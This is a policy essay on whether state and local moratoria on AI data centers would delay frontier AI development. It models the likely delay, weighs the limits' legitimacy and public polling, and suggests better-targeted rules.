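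Spreading one training run over several sites is harder because the chips normally combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Developers can build dedicated fiber links between campuses, or let each campus do more work before it shares results. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. The same year, Google DeepMind researchers tested a method called DiLoCo that cut communication between eight groups of chips 500-fold without making the model worse, but their models were far smaller than frontier models. The main costs, fiber and the time chips spend waiting, are probably small compared with the cost of a $50 billion campus, but a developer would still need permission for each site.

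Finally, developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. State energy and land-use law barely affects this work, although researchers do need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.

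### Why can training move more easily than some inference?

No users are waiting on a training run, so the developer can copy the data to a remote site, train the model there for months and then send it anywhere.

Some inference has to stay closer to its users. Hospitals and governments may require that their data stay in a certain place. Distance also adds delay. A signal in fiber takes at least 25 milliseconds to make a round trip between places 2,500 kilometers apart, roughly the distance from New York to central Texas. That delay can matter for a robot or a voice assistant, which must respond almost instantly. But a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer, and an AI agent may work for hours, so most of their users would not notice it.

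Frontier training works best on a few very large campuses, but a company can run inference at many small sites, each below New York's 50-megawatt threshold. A limit on large data centers would therefore tend to push training out of the state while inference continued at smaller sites.

### How long would the delay be?

Suppose that AI computing capacity doubles every nine months and that state limits remove a fraction *f* of it. The remaining capacity is 1 − *f* times what it would have been, and it has to grow for a while longer to reach any given level:

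delay in months = 9 × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))

Capacity doubles every nine months, so losing some of it causes only a short delay. Losing 10 percent causes a delay of about 1.4 months, losing 25 percent causes 3.7 months, and losing half causes nine months.

The nine-month doubling time is Epoch AI's figure for the capacity that the industry adds each quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimated in January that total capacity was doubling every seven months, with a range of six to eight (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). The total grew faster over that period partly because it includes the surge of 2023. If additions keep growing at their present rate, the total's growth will gradually slow to match. With a seven-month doubling time, losing half the capacity would set the industry back seven months.

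The formula's most important assumption is that no computing capacity relocates. If developers can immediately move four-fifths of the lost capacity elsewhere, a 50 percent loss becomes 10 percent, and a nine-month delay becomes 1.4 months. The formula also assumes that the supply of data center sites is what limits AI development. If developers were short of chips instead, they could put the same chips in other buildings and lose almost nothing.

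The formula treats all of a state's capacity, including existing sites, as lost immediately, but a moratorium stops only new sites. At the nine-month rate, about 60 percent of the capacity in operation a year from now will be new. A one-year freeze in a state with a steady 30 percent share would therefore remove about 18 percent of the total by the end of the year, and less if projects with permits continued. The delay would be about 2.6 months, compared with the 4.6 months the formula gives for a full 30 percent loss.

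Better training methods shorten the delay further. If the computing needed for a given model also halves every eight months, hardware growth and better methods together double effective computing about every four months. Losing half the hardware would then delay a given level of AI ability by about four months. The delay could be longer, because a shortage of chips would also slow the search for better methods.

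### One state, several states or hundreds of towns

The table applies the simple formula to four cases. The Texas share is Bloom Energy's forecast for 2028, as reported in EnergyCapital HTX's *New report predicts major data center boom in Texas by 2028*. Bloom Energy sells on-site power equipment to data centers, so it benefits from talk of a boom. The third row assumes that Virginia and a few other states would bring the group's share to half.

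| Where the limits apply | Share of capacity lost | Delay if nothing moves | Delay if four-fifths moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2% | 8 days | 2 days |
| Texas | 30% | 4.6 months | 3–4 weeks |
| Texas, Virginia and a few others | 50% | 9 months | 1.4 months |
| Local moratoria, October 2026 | 6% | 3–4 weeks | 5 days |

New York acting alone barely changes the total. Texas could matter, but the states around it would compete for the projects it turned away.

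Developers would find it much harder to avoid a group of states that included Texas and Virginia, because the remaining states would soon run short of power lines, turbines and construction workers. Developers probably could not move four-fifths of their projects in that case, so the likely delay is between the last two columns. States could act together without a formal agreement by passing similar laws, as California, New York and Illinois did for frontier safety.

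A group of states that agreed on limits would be hard to hold together. As more states joined, staying out would become more profitable, because the remaining states would get the investment that the group refused. A developer could also offer one member jobs and tax revenue to leave. Virginia is only debating its three-year pause, and Texas has already resumed permitting. West Virginia has barred local limits, so it would probably welcome projects that the group turned away.

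Local opposition is more widespread, but its restrictions have more gaps. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed each affected project in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports the results. Places with moratoria had about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to face delays. Most moratoria did not cover the project's site, began after it had its permit, or would expire before they could affect it. The three projects equal about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected to come online in 2027. The review did not include the Texas permit pause.

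That result is probably the best available evidence on local bans because it is based on projects rather than announced spending. It also misses sites that developers never proposed, however. New rules can raise costs without stopping any projects, and Aton notes that the differences among them add time and expense.

### Do limits already matter nationally?

The industry behaves as if limits in some states could slow or redirect frontier AI. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Long and Webb that developers worried less about New York than about the precedent, since they now had to assume that a pause could happen anywhere. Epoch AI considers local opposition "a real factor" for OpenAI's Stargate sites. The same study found that at least three of the seven American sites will have their own gas plants and at least six will use closed-loop cooling. Those choices probably save time but raise costs,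 so public pressure and waits for grid connections have already changed how developers build.

Technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the November midterms, according to Smith. Some investors feared that a Democratic Congress would slow data center construction, but Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) also cited doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. The fall therefore can't show how much investors expected construction limits to cost. A national policy would also have a much larger effect than a few state ones, because developers could avoid it only by going abroad.

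The record of delays is also ambiguous. More than a quarter of the 110 data center projects due in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), but the research firm behind the figure knew of only nine cancellations. Projects run late for many reasons, including equipment shortages. News reports in spring 2026 claimed that half of that year's American capacity would be delayed or canceled, but Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute this in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* and urge analysts to check individual filings.

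The largest sites have kept growing quickly. Colossus 2 went from cleared land beside an existing building to 946 megawatts in under 16 months. If state and local limits had seriously slowed frontier AI by late 2026, the effect would probably be visible at the largest sites, and so far it isn't.

### Would a delay make AI safer?

A delayed campus may still train the same model in the same way, but supporters argue that delay would give safety researchers time to study today's models before stronger ones arrive, and give Congress time to pass a law or set up a system of audits. Senator Sanders told Long and Webb that "maybe we better slow the process up" to understand AI's effects, including existential threats. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, during which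 developers would write shared safety rules.

Fewer chips would also limit how many copies of a model could run at once. This could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to do most AI research, because a shortage of computing would then slow the development of their successors. A month's delay at that stage might be more useful than a month's delay now, since researchers could examine the systems that worried them. But a state cannot easily time a grid study or a zoning pause to match a particular advance in AI.

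Critics reply that a temporary limit could make later progress more abrupt, because developers would keep improving their methods during the pause and could use them on a large stock of new hardware as soon as it ended. This is often called an overhang. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) and also warned that a pause would push research to countries with weaker safety rules. If a state limit had little effect on total capacity, both the overhang and the benefit of the delay would be small.

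State limits might also help less responsible companies, because they restrict developers based on where they build rather than how carefully they test. A cautious developer with a project in New York could fall behind a reckless one in a state with no limits. A company that starts its generators without waiting for permits gains months on one that follows the rules. If computing power became scarce, some developers might cut safety testing before training, though others might drop less important products first.

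Competition with China is the most common political objection. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told Long and Webb that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. If computing power doubles every seven months, that is a gap of a little over two years, which a nine-month American delay would narrow but not close. The gap between the two countries' models may be much smaller, however, because Chinese developers can use many sites at once and learn from American methods. If the leading American developers would use their lead to work on safety, losing part of it could increase the risk.

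How much a delay helps therefore depends on its purpose. A pause that lasted until outside experts had tested the next generation of models would give developers and officials a reason to get that testing done. New York's pause depends instead on a study unrelated to AI safety. Safety researchers could still use the time, but the order does not require anyone to.

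## Is regulating AI through its infrastructure legitimate and well aimed?

A state can fairly limit data centers to protect the people who live near them. Using the same limits to make AI safer is harder to justify. A rule based on megawatts applies equally to careful and reckless developers, and most opponents of data centers cite concerns such as water, utility bills and noise, not dangerous models. The case for using these limits for AI safety would be strongest if Congress blocked state safety laws and put nothing in their place, which it had not done by early December 2026.

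### The defenders' case

Defenders start with local harms that justify regulation regardless of any concern about AI. Neighbors of a Michigan data center compared its constant noise to a vacuum cleaner in the living room, and the company had to pay a fine under a local noise ordinance, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). Officials in Cheyenne, Wyoming, suspended some discharges from a Meta project after a contractor allegedly contaminated the city's reclaimed water. In Oregon, where large users must now cover their share of grid costs, the biggest utility raised rates for data centers by 30 percent and cut residential rates by 1.3 percent. A legislature that acts on such harms is doing ordinary state business, even if some of its members also fear AI.

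Some popular claims are much weaker. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale electricity costs more than doubled in neighborhoods with data centers. Andy Masley, a blogger who checks claims about AI's environmental effects, replies that Bloomberg's most quoted figure, a 267 percent rise, came from one wholesale pricing point near a closed nuclear plant in New York. It did not measure household bills. Fortune itself says the AI boom has probably had only a marginal effect on prices in most of the country.

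Defenders also argue that a community may refuse a facility without proving it dangerous, as towns do when they turn away landfills and casinos that are legal elsewhere. In 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided that large projects need local voters' approval before they can receive certain tax incentives, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). On this view, residents have as much right to vote no because they distrust AI as because they dislike traffic.

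The boldest argument is that a clumsy tool is better than none. If Congress stopped states from regulating AI models, a state that feared a catastrophe might reasonably use whatever powers it still had. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that local legislators sometimes step in when Congress is gridlocked, perhaps hoping to force it to act.

The strength of the case for regulating AI through its infrastructure depends on what Congress does. The House moratorium of 2025 offered no federal safety rules, so it would have given states a good reason to seek another way to protect their residents. The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules with federal ones. A state that then used electricity law to restrain the same models would be reopening a question Congress had settled nationally. The approach also has to be effective, and a limit in one state mostly leads developers to build their data center campus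 in another.

### A national pause tied to AI safeguards

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez have made no secret of their aim. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called their March 2026 proposal a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". The Senate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data center until Congress passes laws that expressly end the pause and ensure three things:

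- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share the gains from AI, and government policies prevent job losses.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, create union jobs, take no subsidies and have the consent of the communities they affect.

The bill has no end date, and AI safety is only one of its conditions for ending the pause. If Congress created a strict licensing system for frontier models but did nothing about jobs, the pause would continue.

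The bill would block some ways of getting around a state limit. Its ban on upgrades could stop developers from replacing old chips with faster ones at existing sites. It would also ban exports of computing hardware to AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. But Congress would learn very little about the AI during the pause. The quarterly reports the bill requires cover subjects such as water, energy, noise and wages, but not which models a site trains or how their developers test them.

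The AI Now Institute supports a national pause for a somewhat different reason. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a collective action problem in which one town's data center can raise bills across a utility's whole service area, and a developer that meets resistance can move next door. A national pause would give states, towns and utility commissions time to write their own rules. AI Now wants the pause to have a time limit, though it praises the Sanders bill, which has none. It also wants any federal rules to leave states free to adopt stricter ones.

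The AI Now Institute wants to regulate AI as well as data centers, but it mainly describes AI that gives bosses, landlords and corporations more power over workers and tenants. Its argument for a pause therefore doesn't depend on catastrophic risk. A state could address the harms it describes through employment and housing law, which most of the federal proposals would leave largely alone.

*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium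 too, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Democrats will control the House from January.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that hiding the real reasons for a law weakens accountability. If legislators cite water use but hope to slow AI, voters can't judge whether the law worked, and officials will study the wrong problem. A purpose test like the one for nuclear plants would make this worse, because a state that admitted to a safety aim would be more likely to lose in court.

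Defenders can reply that legislators always have mixed motives, and that a law that reduces a real harm gives voters what it promised. This reply is persuasive when the rule fits the harm, but weak when, for example, a pause justified by water shortages also stops campuses with dry cooling.

Some people who worry about AI risk share the critics' concern. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, an essay by a supporter of an international treaty against superintelligence, warns that weak claims about water could discredit later safety bills by association. It also says Sanders himself focused on the right dangers, so its complaint is about how the public would understand the bill.

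A second common objection is that utility commissions employ people who can judge a power line, but not whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A commission could rely on other people's judgment, much as utilities often wait for a building inspector's approval before they turn on the power. But the state would still need qualified AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would override the kind of audit requirement that the commission would be enforcing.

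Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) casts doubt on whether officials know enough even to plan where large electricity users should go, who should supply them and what they should give their communities. This goes too far as an argument against electricity planning, because someone has to approve a monopoly utility's lines and plants. The argument is stronger against a state that attaches a long list of social goals to each grid connection.

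Critics also say that one state's limits burden all the others, and Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that a state can't account for those burdens. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) thinks states have the best claim to regulate purely local matters of health and safety. He would ideally leave frontier AI development mainly to the federal government, because such development is largely interstate commerce.

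But a community that hosts a data center bears burdens, such as turbine noise, for the sake of users all over the world. Refusing to host a building is also much milder than setting rules for a product sold in fifty states. These arguments are strongest when the limit has little effect on AI. If Texas and Virginia together slowed the whole industry, other states could fairly object that they had no vote. A national pause avoids that objection because Congress represents every state.

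Finally, pauses can outlast their purpose, as California's 50-year-old nuclear moratorium shows. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that Oldham County, Kentucky, replaced a 150-day pause on data centers with an indefinite one in November 2025. The county had also dropped a planned exemption for pending applications, and a developer gave up on a 100-megawatt project.

Former Trump aide Alex Pfeiffer argues in the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026) that an industry loses its skilled workers and suppliers when it stops building. This happened to the American nuclear industry, but state moratoria were not the main cause. Data center builders would also keep working in other states during a local pause, so his warning applies better to a national freeze that lasts for years.

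### Which sites would each rule catch?

Suppose a state wants to reduce the danger from frontier models and needs a trigger, a measurable feature that brings a site under its rules. The table shows how three triggers would apply to four invented but realistic sites.

| Site | More than 50 megawatts | More than 100 acres | Training above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training campus (1,000 MW, 800 acres) | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
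| Site that runs a frontier model for users (40 MW, 15 acres) | Wrongly misses it | Wrongly misses it | Wrongly misses it |
| Data center for banks and hospitals (60 MW, 120 acres) | Wrongly catches it | Wrongly catches it | Rightly leaves it out |
| Cryptocurrency mine (100 MW, 30 acres) | Wrongly catches it | Rightly leaves it out | Rightly leaves it out |

All three triggers miss the inference site, although a criminal could misuse a frontier model there. Land area is the least useful trigger. It leaves out the mine only because mining machines fit into a small space, and a developer could avoid the trigger by building taller.

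The training trigger is the best aimed but the hardest to apply. Officials can determine a site's electrical capacity from its plans, but not what its chips will compute. The use can also change after the permit is granted, and a 60-megawatt building with AI chips from 2023 could reach 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. A state that openly regulates training is also the most likely to conflict with a federal law on AI development, and a megawatt rule is safer in court largely because it targets AI training less precisely.

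The megawatt trigger looks much better aimed if the state instead wants to protect its grid. The bank data center and the mine belong in the rule because they use a lot of electricity, and leaving out a 40-megawatt site may be reasonable.

The Sanders bill's definition targets AI more precisely than a simple megawatt limit. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, and sites of any size that develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The definition would cover both AI sites in the table but not a bank data center with ordinary air-cooled racks. It would still cover some cryptocurrency mines, because many use liquid cooling.

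Officials can also ask customers what they compute. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency miners with at least 50 kilowatts of mining equipment. Customers who request power for something else and then mine can face extra costs. AI would be harder to classify, because a site can switch between training and inference.

None of the three triggers depends on how a developer behaves. Suppose one company lets outside experts test its models and protects its models well from theft, while another does neither. If each plans a 500-megawatt campus, a pause delays both equally.

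A pause can also fail to distinguish data centers that harm their neighbors from those that don't. The Washington Examiner's *Data center bans don’t protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026) compares two sites in North Dakota. In Williston, a company built 800 feet from homes and ignored complaints until the county commission voted to cut its power. In Ellendale, another company chose a remote site, held public meetings and used surplus wind power, which reportedly lowered local electricity costs by $5 million in a year. A ban would have stopped both. The Cato Institute adds that moratoria can hold back cloud and quantum computing.

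### Could limits make things worse?

A developer that can't connect to the grid may burn gas on site. TechSpot describes a proposed data center in Texas with its own 7.65-gigawatt gas plant, whose permit allows up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, roughly what six or seven million American cars emit. Pfeiffer, in the Washington Examiner, defends the Box Elder County project in Utah partly because it will generate its own power from gas and so will not raise anyone's electricity bill. But the project would also avoid the utility terms that states use to control large customers, and it would pollute the local air. A state that limits grid connections should limit on-site generators at the same time.

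Construction limits also favor companies that already have large sites. If new capacity became scarce, the owners of existing data centers could charge higher rents, and a new AI company would struggle to find space. The socialist magazine Jacobin has published both sides of this argument. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that a moratorium would probably increase the concentration of wealth it was supposed to reduce. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) replies that the campaign is bringing conservative farmers and suburban families into a coalition against the technology companies. Both could be right, because a campaign can build a useful coalition even if the policy it proposes would help the companies it opposes.

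Masley, who worries about AI risk, expects a shortage of data centers to restrict the use of AI more than its development. Developers short of chips might keep training their next model and give the public a slower or more expensive service. People would then know less about what the newest models can do. His prediction fits a national shortage better than a limit in one state, which would tend to push training out of that state first.

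He also fears that voters will treat a data center ban as the toughest possible AI policy and lose interest in rules for models. The polling so far doesn't support this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 68 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That share barely changed over four months in which opposition to data centers rose sharply. But a poll can't show whether legislators who have passed a moratorium will still spend time on a safety bill.

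### What are opponents worried about?

Americans turned against local data centers quickly. A November 2025 survey found them almost evenly divided, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). By March, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71 percent opposed, compared with 53 percent who opposed a local nuclear plant. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that majorities of both parties were opposed in June. The main exception is a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, reported in Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026).

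| Poll | When | Oppose a data center nearby | Support one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | About 25% |
| University of Virginia | June 2026 | 65% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% |
| Milltown Partners | By July 2026 | 34% | 38% |

Annenberg's numbers are lower than Gallup's partly because a quarter of its respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data center. Even in the Milltown poll, nearly half supported a temporary construction ban and only 16 percent opposed one. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90 percent of public comments at local meetings were negative, but people who attend these meetings are rarely typical of their town.

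When pollsters ask people why they oppose data centers, they mostly mention local effects. Half of the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. Masley calculates from the same answers that between 14 and 27 percent mentioned AI. The University of Virginia found that opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". In the survey that the Salata Institute describes, people's views of how a data center would affect local quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

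Changes over time support the same conclusion. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. In the summer survey, 39 percent expected that effect to be negative over the next ten years and 18 percent expected it to be positive. Heavy AI users were much more optimistic about the technology than people who never used it, but 60 percent of the heavy users still opposed a data center nearby. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that the share of Americans who thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent between January and August.

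*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that people's stated reasons for opposing data centers are the real ones. It argues that people distrust AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and then repeat whatever complaint is available. As evidence, it notes that data centers are less popular than coal plants, which are far more harmful to their neighbors. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a Pew finding that living near a data center hardly changes what people think of them, which gives this view some support.

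General distrust probably makes people readier to believe bad news about a local project. But even the LessWrong essay, which argues that existential risk should matter more to the public, concludes that it plays only a small part in opposition to data centers. A state could honestly claim broad public support for limits that protect water, bills and neighborhoods, and strong support for regulating AI. It could not claim that voters who want to stop a local data center have endorsed using data centers to control frontier models.

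A rich developer may also be able to buy off much local opposition without making its models any safer. The University of Virginia asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. Paying that to everyone in a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, or half a percent of the price of a $50 billion campus. The question was hypothetical, however, and some people would not be persuaded, since 22 percent wanted more than $1 million.

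### How could a state design better limits?

A state should begin by giving its real reasons. If it wants to protect the grid, it should say so in the law and set a threshold that fits the grid. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and his allies are discussing rules that would protect other customers from data centers' electricity costs, require reports on water and power use, and ban secrecy agreements between developers and public agencies. Environmental justice groups want a three-year moratorium instead. The ban on secrecy agreements would help under either policy, because residents can't judge a project whose terms they don't know.

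Limits tied to measured harms avoid many of the targeting problems. A state could set a maximum noise level at the nearest home, cap water use in dry months, and require a data center to use less power when the grid is short. These rules would stop or change the Williston project without affecting the one in Ellendale. South Dakota chose a version of this approach when it rejected a moratorium, required large data centers to cover their own costs, and left local governments free to block them.

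If a state still wants a pause, it should set an end date and use the time to gather evidence. Brookings recommends collecting data and making projects more transparent, since estimates of data centers' effects vary widely and companies keep much of the information to themselves. A 12-month pause could require a published study by month nine and then expire unless its supporters won a legislative vote to extend it. California's nuclear moratorium, by contrast, remains in force until the state finds that a federally approved way to dispose of the waste exists or legislators change the law.

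AI safety belongs in a separate law that states its purpose and is enforced by people who understand frontier models. That law would be more exposed to federal preemption than a data center rule, but voters could see what it was for, and it could treat careful and reckless developers differently. If Congress overrode it, the state's rules on noise, water and electricity could remain in force because they would serve separate purposes.
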